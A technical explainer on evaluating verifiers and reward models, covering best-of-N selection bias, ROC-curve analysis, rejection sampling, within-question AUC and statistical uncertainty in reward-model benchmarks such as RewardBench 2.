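The winners' average score, which an evaluator might report when there are no labels, is biased upward because selection favours outputs that the judge happened to overrate. It rises with N even if every candidate is equally good. With 16 equally good candidates and normally distributed noise in the judge's scores with a standard deviation of 1, the winner's score is on average 1.77 above its true value.

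Shah and Li's remedy is to have the judge score each output several times, then use some of the scores to select the winner and the others to evaluate it. With three scores per output, for example, the evaluator selects the winner using two scores and measures it with the third, then averages the results over the three ways of dividing the scores. This removes the bias if the judge's errors are independent from one scoring to the next, but it doesn't help if the judge consistently overrates a certain kind of answer.

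Schweisthal and colleagues stored 512 outputs from each of three language models for 1,319 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and used a small open reward model to choose among them. As N grew, the chosen outputs' scores kept rising, but their accuracy peaked and then fell.

### How the ROC curve determines accuracy

*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows exactly how best-of-N accuracy depends on the verifier. For a single question whose answers are either right or wrong, that accuracy depends only on π and the verifier's ROC curve for that question. Two verifiers with the same curve therefore give the same accuracy at every N, even if they work differently.

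The case N = 2 is easy to derive. Both outputs are correct with probability π², and then the winner is certainly correct. One is correct and the other incorrect with probability 2π(1 − π), and the correct one wins with a probability equal to the AUC. So

$$\text{accuracy at } N=2 \;=\; \pi^2 + 2\pi(1-\pi)\cdot\text{AUC}$$

The reward model in the earlier table of 100 outputs had an AUC of 0.825, and 30% of the outputs were correct. If those outputs were typical of one question, its best-of-2 accuracy would be 0.09 + 0.42 × 0.825, or 43.7%.

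For larger N, it is easier to calculate how often selection fails, which happens when an incorrect output wins. Any of the N outputs could be that winner, and each is incorrect with probability 1 − π. Suppose an incorrect output has a score that a share $F$ of all incorrect outputs exceed, and let $T(F)$ be the true positive rate at that point on the ROC curve. Each of the other N − 1 outputs then scores lower with probability

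$$\psi(F) = (1-\pi)(1-F) + \pi(1-T(F))$$

All N − 1 of them must do so. For a randomly chosen incorrect output, $F$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the accuracy is

$$1 - N(1-\pi)\int_0^1 \psi(F)^{N-1}\,dF$$

For a perfect verifier, $T(F)$ is always 1, and the expression reduces to the upper reference line.

As N grows, $\psi(F)^{N-1}$ shrinks towards zero except where $F$ is very small, so only the far left of the ROC curve still matters. If $s$ is the slope of the curve at the origin, accuracy approaches

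$$\frac{s\pi}{s\pi + 1-\pi}$$

Correct outputs are over-represented by a factor of $s$ among the very highest scores, so by Bayes' rule, the odds that the winner is correct approach the generator's odds multiplied by $s$ as N grows. With a slope of 9, accuracy approaches 90% if π = 0.5, 50% if π = 0.1 and only 8% if π = 0.01. A perfect verifier would reach 63% in the last case with just 100 samples. If a verifier gives some correct outputs a higher score than any incorrect one, accuracy instead approaches 100%.

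### Why results at small N do not predict results at large N

Best-of-2 accuracy depends on the area under the ROC curve, while the limit as N grows depends on the curve's slope at one end. Verifier A from the earlier examples, which accepts 95% of correct outputs and 30% of incorrect ones, has the same AUC (0.825) as the reward model above. The table compares them at π = 0.3, with ties broken at random.

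| N | Reward model | Verifier A | Perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 2 | 43.7% | 43.7% | 51.0% |
| 4 | 57.8% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 8 | 67.8% | 57.3% | 94.2% |
| 16 | 71.6% | 57.6% | 99.7% |
| Limit | 72.0% | 57.6% | 100% |

A best-of-2 test could not distinguish the reward model from A, but by N = 16 the reward model is 14 points ahead. Its slope at the origin is 6, because 60% of correct outputs and 10% of incorrect ones have a high score. A's slope is 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2.

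The differences can be far larger. Suppose that one output in 1,000 is a wrong answer with some odd feature that makes the reward model score it above everything else. At N = 8, fewer than 1% of the sets contain such an output, and accuracy falls only from 67.8% to about 67%. At N = 1,000, about 63% of the sets contain one, and accuracy is about 26%. At N = 5,000, accuracy is below 1%. If the rare output were instead a correct answer that the reward model always scored highest, accuracy would be 68% at N = 8 and over 99% at N = 5,000.

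Dorner and colleagues proved this in general. For any verifier whose accuracy tends to a limit below 100% as N grows, and any finite range of N, there are two other verifiers whose accuracy is as close as you like to the first one's throughout that range, but tends to 0% for one and 100% for the other.

A concave ROC curve, whose slope never increases from left to right, rules out some of these possibilities. With such a curve, a higher score is never weaker evidence of correctness than a lower one, so accuracy can't fall as N grows. When answers are simply right or wrong, overoptimisation in best-of-N therefore requires a curve that is not concave, like the one with the odd wrong answers. But concavity rules out only a decline, so accuracy that has begun to level off could still climb to 100%.

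Estimating the slope directly is also difficult. If an evaluator has 1,000 incorrect outputs for a question, only about ten of them lie in the leftmost 1% of the curve, and the region that matters for N = 1,000 is even smaller. It is safer to test at the N the developer plans to use, though this can take a lot of computation. "Let's Verify Step by Step" (Lightman et al., 2023), a study of step-by-step supervision, selected among as many as 1,860 solutions per problem.

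### Experiments on GSM8K and MATH500

Dorner and colleagues tested their theory with language models from the Qwen3 and Llama families as both generators and verifiers. The verifiers reasoned about each answer before scoring it from 0 to 10, and in most experiments they averaged five such scores. The team also collected 1,000 answers to each of a small number of GSM8K questions, estimated the ROC curves, and compared the predicted accuracy with the accuracy in simulated selection.

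The predictions were very close to the simulated results. On one question, where the generator was the small Qwen3-1.7B, several verifiers had almost identical accuracy up to N = 3 and then diverged, as the theory allows. However, the curves and the simulated selection both used the same 1,000 answers. The match therefore confirms the algebra but doesn't show that a curve estimated from one sample would predict results on another.

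The results on whole test sets are more informative, because the theory covers only single questions. When Qwen3-1.7B generated answers to GSM8K, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B were equally good verifiers at small N, but a noticeable gap opened as N grew. A developer who had compared them only at small N might have chosen the smaller verifier without seeing this gap. The experiments on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, mainly compared best-of-N with a method that stops at the first acceptable answer.

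### Accepting the first output above a threshold

Instead of fixing N, a developer can keep drawing outputs until one passes a threshold, a method called *rejection sampling*. Its accuracy on one question is the verifier's precision, and the average number of draws is

$$\frac{1}{\pi t + (1-\pi)f}$$

where $t$ and $f$ are again the true and false positive rates. At π = 0.3, this gives the figures from the first comparison of the two verifiers: 58% accuracy after 2.0 draws with A, and 77% after 3.2 draws with the stricter B.

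Best-of-N with the same verifiers does much worse for a similar number of samples. A's best-of-2 accuracy is 44%, while B reaches 55% at N = 3 and 62% at N = 4. This is because best-of-N draws all N samples even if the first is acceptable, and must return one even if the verifier would reject them all. Rejection sampling stops once the verifier accepts an output, which leaves more draws for cases where the first candidates are rejected.

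Dorner and colleagues proved that, for a concave ROC curve, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N with the same average number of samples. They also found rejection sampling more accurate on GSM8K and MATH500, though the gap closed as the number of samples grew. In theory, the accuracy of both methods approaches the same limit. For a verifier that only returns yes or no, that limit is the verifier's precision, which is why A's column in the table stops at 57.6%.

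Best-of-N still has practical advantages. A developer knows in advance how much compute it will take and can generate all the outputs at once, whereas rejection sampling may go on for a long time on a hard question. At π = 0.01, B would need more than nine draws on average. Evaluators therefore cap the number of draws, and how they treat questions that reach the cap affects the result. Dorner and colleagues stopped after 25 draws and counted the question as wrong, while *When Does Verification Pay Off?* stopped after ten and kept the last answer, which could be right by luck.

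Running the verifier several times on each output and taking a majority vote can raise the limit on accuracy, but it can also lower it. In an example by Iyengar, 40% of outputs are correct (π = 0.4), and the verifier always accepts 90% of the correct answers and always rejects the rest. It accepts each answer in a larger group, 60% of the wrong answers, on 75% of calls, and each of the remaining 40% on 5% of calls, so its false positive rate on a single call is 47%. With enough calls, the majority vote accepts every answer in the larger group and none in the smaller. The false positive rate rises to 60%, and the limit on accuracy falls from 56% to 50%. Voting removes the verifier's random errors on the smaller group, but it also removes its occasional correct rejections of answers in the larger group.

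### Computing AUC within questions

The formulas above need the AUC within a single question, and an AUC pooled over many questions can be far from it.

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, give an example in which a generator answers two questions ten times each, getting nine right on the first and one right on the second. Scoring every answer to the first question 1 and every answer to the second 0 gives a pooled AUC of 0.90. Within each question all the scores tie, so the AUC is 0.5, selection is random, and accuracy stays at 50% for any N.

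Putting the pooled AUC and the average π of 0.5 into the best-of-2 formula would give 70%, which no verifier could reach. Even a perfect verifier would succeed 99% of the time on the easy question and 19% on the hard one, an average of 59%.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, separates the two kinds of comparison. If λ is the share of correct–incorrect pairs that come from the same question, then

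$$\text{AUC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUC}_{\text{between}}$$

In the two-question example, λ is 18%. In a real test set with many questions it is usually tiny, so the pooled AUC measures almost nothing about selection. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues compared these AUCs for the *logit gap*, which indicates how strongly a generator prefers its top choice for the next word fragment. The AUC was 0.583 for answers to the same question and 0.801 for answers to different questions. On average, 99% of pairs came from different questions, and the pooled AUC was 0.799.

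Bulut also tested a score that doesn't use the content of the answer. It rated each of 192,315 solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 by how often the other attempts at the same problem were correct, and its AUC was 0.873. In another experiment, Bulut trained a small classifier to predict success from a model's internal state after four tokens. Its AUC was 0.849 when pooled across problems, but 0.496 within problems, which is no better than chance.

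Neither of these scores came from a reward model that took the full solution as input. The gap can be much smaller for a model that does, as it was for Iyengar's verifier, but a reader can't tell from a pooled AUC whether the gap is large or small.

The method of averaging across questions also matters. Rearranging the best-of-2 formula gives the improvement over the generator on one question:

$$2\pi(1-\pi)\left(\text{AUC}-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

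An AUC of 0.8 adds 15 percentage points to best-of-2 accuracy if π = 0.5 but only 3 if π = 0.05. An evaluator who wants to predict best-of-2 accuracy should therefore weight each question by π(1 − π), which gives the most weight to questions that the generator gets right about half the time. With equal numbers of outputs per question, counting every within-question pair once gives nearly the same weights. An equal-weight average, which Zhou, Zhu and colleagues use for their main results, instead measures how well the score ranks answers to a typical problem.

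A score that only identifies easy questions is still useful for deciding where to draw extra samples. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues used the logit gap early in each answer to decide how many answers to draw, and the gap near the end to weight the answers in a vote. This gave 79.5% accuracy with 82% fewer tokens than a simple majority vote over 256 answers, which gave 78.7%.

### Verifier gain across model families

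*When Does Verification Pay Off?* compared 37 models on nine benchmarks using verifier gain (the verifier's precision minus the generator's accuracy). Gains were largest when the generator and verifier came from different families and smallest when a model checked its own answers. Models that solved problems more accurately produced larger gains when verifying answers from other families, but not when verifying their own.

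One explanation is that models tend to accept answers resembling those they would write. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers from generators whose solutions were similar to their own, and across model families the gain fell as similarity rose. Another possible explanation is that some models have already checked their work while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A second check by the same model might then find little that the first one missed.

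Gains were larger on mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than on questions that depend on factual knowledge. A filled Sudoku grid is much easier to check than to produce, whereas checking an obscure fact requires much the same knowledge as recalling it.

The researchers tested verifier gain by running rejection sampling with 144 generator–verifier pairs. Predicted and actual gains correlated, considerably more strongly with a limit of ten attempts than with three. This supports using verifier gain to rank pairs, but the size of the gain is less certain because the researchers calculated precision over whole benchmarks, which mix easy and hard questions.

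In the two-question example, a verifier that accepts every answer to the easy question and rejects every answer to the hard one has a precision of 90% and an apparent gain of 40 points. In practice, the developer would accept the first answer to the easy question, run out of attempts on the hard one and end up with the same 50% accuracy as without a verifier. Real verifiers are less extreme, but Zhou, Xu and colleagues found that they also accept correct answers more readily on easy problems, so some of their measured gain may not appear in practice.

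### What to report

Evaluators should report a best-of-N result with π, accuracy at several values of N, and both reference lines at each value. The values should go up to the N the developer plans to use, because a curve that stops at N = 8 doesn't show accuracy at N = 256. Evaluators should also state M and how the calculation handles ties.

For tasks with short final answers, a majority vote among the same N outputs is a useful third comparison because it needs no verifier. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) compares a trained verifier with a majority vote at N = 32. On Countdown, a puzzle in which arithmetic is used to reach a target number, 3.1% of the verifier's selections were wrong, compared with 24.7% for the majority vote. On GSM8K, the difference was within the noise.

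Those figures cover only prompts with at least one correct and one incorrect output among the samples. This isolates the verifier's contribution, but it changes both reference lines. A perfect verifier scores 100%, and the lower line is the generator's accuracy on those prompts alone. Suppose all outputs are correct on 50% of prompts and all are incorrect on another 20%. A verifier that selects a correct output on 80% of the remaining prompts would have an overall accuracy of 74%, against 80% for a perfect one. Reporting the share of prompts in each group lets readers convert between accuracy on the mixed prompts and overall accuracy.

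The report should also include the compute used for verification. In *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025), verifiers that reasoned at length and chose among 8 outputs beat ordinary reward models that chose among 64, by 4.3% to 6.6%, for the same total compute. Comparing them at equal N would have ignored the extra compute that the reasoning verifiers used on each output. If compute had been judged by N alone, the ordinary reward models would have seemed to use eight times as much.

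The report should also define what counted as correct, because solutions that reach the right final answer through flawed reasoning can inflate both reference lines and the verifier's result.

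## Sample size and uncertainty in a comparison

A reward model's benchmark score depends partly on which prompts the evaluator happened to collect. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's prompts as a random draw from a much larger population of possible prompts. An evaluator can then estimate how far the measured score is likely to be from the average over that population. The estimate accounts only for random variation in which prompts were drawn, not for wrong labels or for prompts that differ from those a developer will meet in use.

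### The interval around one score

If a reward model succeeds on a share $p$ of $n$ prompts, the standard error of its score is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The simplest 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. Across many benchmarks, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true value.

RewardBench 2 has 160 prompts that test precise instruction following, and three of the 21 leading models each got 67 of them right, or 41.9%. The standard error is 3.9 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 34% to 50%. Fourteen of the 21 models have scores inside that interval. The model that scored 42.5% got only one more prompt right than those three.

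The simple interval fails when a score is close to 0% or 100%. A judge that gets 20 out of 20 right has a standard error of zero, which would imply that its accuracy is exactly 100%. The Wilson interval, which Edwin Wilson published in 1927, avoids this. It contains every true accuracy under which the measured score would be unsurprising, and it uses the standard error that each of those accuracies would imply. With $z = 1.96$, its two ends are

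$$\frac{p+\frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

The Wilson interval for 20 out of 20 is 84% to 100%. For 67 out of 160 it is 34.5% to 49.6%, almost the same as the simple interval. It is also useful for small audits. Huang, Tang and colleagues found serious errors in 10 of 20 proofs that the graders had accepted but GPT-5-mini had rejected, and the Wilson interval for that share is 30% to 70%.

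### The average over six domains

RewardBench 2's headline score weights its six domains equally, so its standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{6}\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{6}\frac{p_j(1-p_j)}{n_j}}$$

For the 21 leading models, this gives an interval of about ±2.3 points, or ±2.1 for the leader. These intervals are approximate because the Ties domain score is not a simple share of prompts.

Weighting the domains equally makes the interval wider. The three smallest domains contain 24% of the prompts but contribute 91% of the variance in the leader's average. If every prompt counted equally, the leader's interval would shrink to about ±1.4 points. An evaluator may still have good reasons to weight the domains equally, but the average is then less precise than a reader would expect from 1,865 prompts.

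Malik and colleagues publish the scores without intervals. If two models' errors were independent, the variances of their scores would add, so a reader would need a gap of about 3.2 points to conclude that one model was better. The leader scored 84.1 and the next model 82.1, a gap too small to separate them. The leader's 3.6-point advantage over the third model is probably real. The eleven models in places 8 to 18 are within 2.9 points of one another, so their order is very weak evidence of which ones are better.

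### Only disagreements carry information

The 3.2-point threshold is too strict because all the models answered the same prompts. An unusually hard set of prompts lowers every model's score, and much of that effect cancels when the evaluator subtracts one score from another.

Suppose reward models H and K both take the 160-prompt test. H gets 72 right and K gets 64.

| | K right | K wrong |
|---|---|---|
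| H right | 56 | 16 |
| H wrong | 8 | 80 |

Both models are right or both are wrong on 136 prompts, so only the other 24 can show which model is better. If the models were equally good, we would expect each to win about half of those 24. *McNemar's test* calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as the observed 16 to 8. This would happen 15% of the time, so H's 5-point lead could easily be luck. A split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 would occur only 2% of the time.

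The same reasoning gives the number of prompts an evaluator needs. Score each prompt +1 if only the first model is right, −1 if only the second is right, and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores is the gap in accuracy, $\delta$. If the models disagree on a share $d$ of prompts, the variance of the scores is $d - \delta^2$. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, the evaluator needs

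$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{d-\delta^2}{\delta^2}$$

The 80% is the test's *power*. It determines the 0.84 in the formula, and the significance level determines the 1.96.

| Share of prompts with disagreement | 1-point gap | 2-point gap | 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7,800 | 2,000 | 310 |
| 15% | 11,800 | 2,900 | 460 |
| 30% | 23,500 | 5,900 | 930 |

When two models disagree on 15% of prompts, detecting a 2-point gap in accuracy takes about 2,900 prompts. If the models were tested on different prompts and were each about 80% accurate, detecting the same gap would take about 6,300 prompts per model. At the same 15% disagreement, a domain with 160 prompts is large enough to reliably detect only gaps of about 8 points or more.

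An evaluator planning a benchmark has to guess $d$. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared over 100,000 pairs of language models on many benchmarks and found that the variance of the difference between two models is usually close to $p(1-p)$, the variance of one model's results. For two models that are both about 80% accurate, this implies that they disagree on about 16% of prompts, compared with 32% if their errors were independent.

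If reward models follow the same rule, the interval around the gap between two similar models is about as wide as the interval around one model's score. A reader of the RewardBench 2 table would then need a gap of about 2.3 points, rather than 3.2, to tell two models apart, and the leader's 2-point lead would still be too small. However, Wang studied models that answer questions rather than models that score answers. Two reward models built on the same base model and trained on similar data may disagree less often, which would make smaller gaps detectable. Anyone with the prompt-level results can count the disagreements, so publishing those results is more useful than publishing an interval for each model.

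Miller gives an invented example in which two models, Galleon and Dreadnought, take three tests. Dreadnought wins two, by 3.1 and 2.7 points, and Galleon wins the third by 2.5. Dreadnought wins more tests, but only Galleon's lead has good evidence behind it. The test Galleon won has 5,000 questions, and the standard error of its lead is 0.7 points. Dreadnought's leads have standard errors of 2.1 and 1.7 points, so both could be chance.

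### Small test sets

Miller recommends standard errors based on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) object in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this approximation makes confidence intervals too narrow when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions. Specialised tests are often that small because expert labels are expensive.

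One simulation study measured how often different kinds of 95% interval contained the true accuracy. It drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1 and generated 200 sets of results for each accuracy at each of several test sizes. With 100 questions, the simple interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. The *bootstrap*, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the test questions, also gave intervals that were too narrow. Wilson intervals contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time even on very small tests, as did Bayesian intervals that treat every accuracy as equally likely beforehand.

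The 2.5-point shortfall is an average over easy and difficult cases. In an exact calculation for 100 questions, the simple interval contains the true accuracy 94.3% of the time when that accuracy is 50%, but only 87.7% of the time when it is 95%. Reward models often score above 90% on safety prompts, and good verifiers may have false positive rates of a few percent, so the simple interval tends to be least reliable for the results that matter most in those tests.

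The two papers disagree less than the title of the second suggests. Miller recommends the approximation for tests with many questions. Bowyer and colleagues accept it for tests with thousands, but decline to name a cutoff because the number needed depends on the case. They argue that the better methods are as easy to use and do no worse on large tests. This seems right for a single proportion, where there is little reason to use the simple interval even on a large test.

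Bowyer and colleagues' case is somewhat weaker for complicated comparisons. In simulations of paired models and of related questions, only the Bayesian methods had the right coverage on small tests, but they had an advantage because they assumed the same statistical model that had generated the data. When the simulations were rerun with wrong assumptions about accuracy, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the simple ones, though a real benchmark could depart from the assumptions in other ways. For two models on the same prompts, the exact form of McNemar's test is another safe choice, since it uses no normal approximation.

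Measures such as precision, F1 and AUC are not averages over independent prompts, so the formula for a proportion doesn't apply to them. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for ordinary averages but accepts it for more complicated measures. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals were also too narrow for F1 on a small test, and they recommend a Bayesian interval calculated from the four counts of right and wrong acceptances and rejections.

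### Several outputs from one prompt

All these formulas assume that each result is an independent draw, but results for outputs from the same prompt usually aren't independent. For example, a verifier that misinterprets a problem may score most of the answers to it incorrectly.

Let $m$ be the number of outputs per prompt and $\rho$ the correlation between a verifier's successes on two outputs from the same prompt. The variance of the average is larger than the simple formula implies by a factor called the *design effect*:

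$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

In the earlier comparison of verifiers A and B, the developer tested both on 4,000 outputs, 8 for each of 500 problems. If $\rho$ is 0.2, the design effect is 2.4, and the 4,000 outputs are equivalent to about 1,670 independent ones. If $\rho$ is 1, they are equivalent to 500.

The 500 problems are easily enough to show that B is more accurate than A at this base rate. B was 9.5 points more accurate. If their errors are independent, A and B disagree on about 31% of outputs, and the standard error of the gap is 0.9 points before allowing for clustering. In the worst case, with a design effect of 8, the standard error is 2.4 points and the 95% interval for the gap is about 5 to 14 points. With that design effect, 500 problems would not be enough to detect a gap of 2 points.

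An evaluator can calculate the standard error without estimating $\rho$. If every prompt has the same number of outputs, the evaluator can average the results within each prompt and calculate the standard error from those averages. For groups of unequal size, Miller gives a formula for *clustered standard errors*, a method from the social sciences that adds up the correlations within each group.

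The correction can be large. Miller calculated simple and clustered standard errors for Anthropic's models on three tests. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the simple one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which translates each of 250 mathematics problems into several languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. An evaluator would need more than nine times as many questions to reduce the clustered standard error on DROP to the size of the simple one.

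Reward-model benchmarks also contain clusters of comparisons that share a prompt, such as RM-Bench's nine style combinations for each prompt or the ten pairs formed from five outputs. In both cases, the number of prompts is a better guide to precision than the number of comparisons.

### An example from legal reward models

In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) report uncertainty much more fully than most work on reward models does. They trained language models to prefer legal answers that the supplied documents support, or a refusal when the documents don't contain the answer. They give Wilson intervals for accuracy, exact McNemar tests for comparisons and bootstrap intervals for the average difference in score. They also estimate the power of their tests and repeat a main training run with three random seeds.

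On 373 pairs from ContextualJudgeBench, a general test of answers based on documents, training raised Ministral-8B's accuracy from 56.8% to 72.7% with the first seed, and to 71.6% and 71.9% with two others. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.6 points, while the Wilson interval for the first run was 67.9% to 76.9%. Reporting only the spread across seeds would have made the result look several times more precise than it was, because all three runs used the same test pairs.

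Their legal benchmark shows why clusters matter. It starts from 100 questions, each with six sets of supporting documents. Four language models answered every version, and the researchers formed pairs from the four answers, so a single refusal can appear in three pairs. They properly split the data by question, which prevents related pairs from being divided between the training and test sets, but it also means that the 156 test pairs come from only about ten questions.

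Training raised accuracy on those pairs from 56.4% to 91.7% in the length-balanced version of the benchmark. Treating the pairs as independent gives an interval of 86% to 95% for the second figure. If $\rho$ were 0.2, the design effect would be about 4, and the interval would widen to about 79% to 97%. The 35-point improvement would still be clear, at least for questions like these ten, but a much smaller one would not. On 280 pairs from about twenty questions, the same model scored 67.6% after training on general data and 66.0% when the original legal pairs were added to that data. That gap is too small to show whether the legal pairs helped or hurt.

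Franzone and colleagues estimate about a 90% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 50% to 60% with 156 pairs. By the formula above, this holds if the two models disagree on about 16% of pairs and the pairs are independent. At accuracies near 50%, Wang's rule suggests disagreement nearer 25%, which would lower that chance to about 72% before accounting for clustering.

### Repeated runs of a judge

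A reward model that outputs a number normally gives the same score every time, but a language model acting as a judge may change its verdict from one run to the next. Wang calls this *prediction noise* and calls the luck in choosing prompts *data noise*. Averaging $K$ verdicts on each prompt reduces only the prediction noise:

$$\text{variance of the score} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\text{variance between prompts} + \frac{\text{average variance within a prompt}}{K}\right)$$

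Miller considers a case where the chance of success on a question is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Two runs per question then cut the variance by a third and four runs cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

Averaging over runs can help more in a paired comparison, because pairing removes much of the data noise. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, Wang estimates that the smallest difference an unpaired comparison can establish is about 11 points. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing plus averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4. A judge that only picks one of two answers probably varies less between runs than a model writing programs, so averaging may help it less.

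Five runs on 160 prompts give 800 verdicts, but these form 160 clusters of five and should not be counted as 800 separate prompts. The spread between runs also cannot replace a confidence interval. Wang gives the example of two deterministic models that get 50 and 52 of 100 true-or-false questions right. Their scores do not vary between runs, yet a new set of 100 questions could easily move either score by 5 points.

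Setting a judge's temperature to zero, so that it always chooses its most probable verdict, also removes the variation between runs. Miller advises against using this to reduce noise. In one of his examples, a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, it always gets the same half of the questions right and the other half wrong. The variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. A single run is as noisy as before, and averaging more runs no longer helps.

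(Some reward models also attach a margin of error to each score, for example from the spread among copies trained with different seeds, as *RewardUQ* (2026) describes, but that is separate from the uncertainty in a measured accuracy.)

### Correlations across reward models

When developers correlate reward models' benchmark scores with their results in use, the sample consists of reward models, not prompts.

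The statistician Ronald Fisher found a convenient way to calculate an interval for a correlation $r$ across $n$ models. The quantity

$$\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

is approximately normally distributed with a standard error of $1/\sqrt{n-3}$. The evaluator transforms $r$, adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, and transforms the two ends back.

Malik and colleagues report a correlation of 0.87 between RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-N results across 113 reward models. If the models were independent, the 95% interval would be 0.82 to 0.91. With only nine models, the same correlation would have an interval of 0.49 to 0.97.

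The 113 models are not independent, however. Malik and colleagues trained many of them themselves from a limited number of base models and two collections of preferences, varying the seeds, learning rates and number of passes through the data. Two models that differ only in their seed will probably have similar benchmark scores and similar results in use, so the second adds little information. If the 113 models gave only as much information as 30 independent ones, the interval would be 0.74 to 0.94, and the correlation would still be strong. Resampling whole families of models rather than single ones would give a more reliable interval.

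Much smaller samples are common. Razin and colleagues' correlations of 0.20 and −0.54 came from six reward models, and even the stronger correlation has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.94 to 0.48.

### Six models in Personalized RewardBench

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can recognise what a particular user wants. It has 2,830 pairs of answers to questions about the arts, lifestyle and society. Each question comes with a list of points that matter to the person who asked it. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covers those points and another that avoids them. Human raters gave both kinds fairly high marks for factual accuracy and relevance.

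To validate the benchmark, Ma and colleagues used each of six reward models for best-of-16 selection and for PPO training of a small language model. Another language model judged how well the resulting answers covered the user's points.

| Reward model | Average accuracy | Rank by accuracy | Rank in best-of-16 | Rank in PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 68.5% | 2 | 5 | 4 |
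| Skywork-V2-1B | 66.9% | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Skywork-V2-3B | 66.8% | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9% | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4% | 6 | 2 | 2 |

On Ma and colleagues' benchmark, the Spearman correlation between accuracy and results was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. For two earlier personalised benchmarks, the correlation was 0.09 each for best-of-16, and 0.03 and 0.14 for PPO. Ma and colleagues conclude that their benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will steer a policy.

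Six models are too few to support that conclusion. Fisher's method, which is only rough for so few models, gives confidence intervals for the correlation of −0.70 to 0.88 for best-of-16 and −0.63 to 0.91 for PPO. Random rankings of six models would reach a correlation of at least 0.26 about 33% of the time, and at least 0.37 about 25% of the time. With six models, a Spearman correlation has to reach 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. The advantage over the earlier benchmarks is no more certain, because swapping two neighbouring models in one ranking could change the correlation from 0.09 to 0.26.

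The new benchmark does better on measures that give most weight to the top places, such as NDCG, where it scored 0.92 for best-of-16, compared with 0.66 and 0.70 for the others. It ranked InternLM2-7B first, and that model also gave the best results. This is encouraging, but a random ranking of the six models would do the same one time in six. The benchmark also ranked InternLM2-1.8B last, more than 11 points behind the next model, although InternLM2-1.8B came second in both uses.

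Ma and colleagues anticipate the objection that six is too few. They calculate Wilson intervals for each model's accuracy in each domain and find that these extend only about 3 points either way. They conclude that the rankings are robust because each accuracy is based on roughly a thousand pairs.

Those intervals describe how much each model's accuracy might change with a new set of prompts. But the correlation is supposed to hold for reward models in general, so the relevant uncertainty is how much the correlation might change with a new set of reward models. Even if Ma and colleagues had tested each model on a million pairs and knew its accuracy exactly, they would still have only six data points. The six models also come from only two families, three from each, which may reduce the information further.

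The intervals are also too wide to settle the order of these six models. Averaged over the three domains, they are about ±1.8 points, while three of the models are within 1.1 points of one another. A paired test might distinguish some models that separate intervals can't.

Detecting a correlation across reward models reliably requires enough models, and adding prompts does not make up for having too few. An evaluator needs about 29 independent reward models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5. Testing that many takes a lot of compute with PPO, which requires a training run for each one, but much less with best-of-N, where every reward model can score the same stored outputs.

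### Choosing the best of many

The highest benchmark score in a group of reward models is likely to be too high, like the winner's score in best-of-N selection. Suppose 20 reward models are equally good and each average has a standard error of 1.2 points, as on RewardBench 2. If their errors are independent, the top score will be about 2.2 points above the true value on average. But the models are tested on the same prompts, so they share some of the error. If half of the variance is shared, as Wang's rule implies, the top score will be about 1.6 points above the typical model's on average.

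The same thing happens when a developer tries several versions of one model and reports the best. Malik and colleagues list the top reward model across seeds and training settings for each combination of base model and training data. They try two sets of instructions for language-model judges and keep the better result, and they report the best checkpoint from several PPO runs. They disclose all of this, and it is a reasonable way for a developer to get a good model, but the resulting scores are not directly comparable with those of models that had only one try. If a judge's two sets of instructions are equally good, reporting the higher result adds about half a point to its average score, under the same assumptions as above.

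Choosing settings on the test set has a similar effect. Franzone and colleagues compared eleven combinations of training settings on the same 373 test pairs used for their main results. Accuracy ranged from 69.4% to 73.7%, and they used the best combination for later models. The interval around each score is about ±4.6 points, so some of the best combination's lead may be due to chance. This could account for only a point or two of their 16-point improvement.

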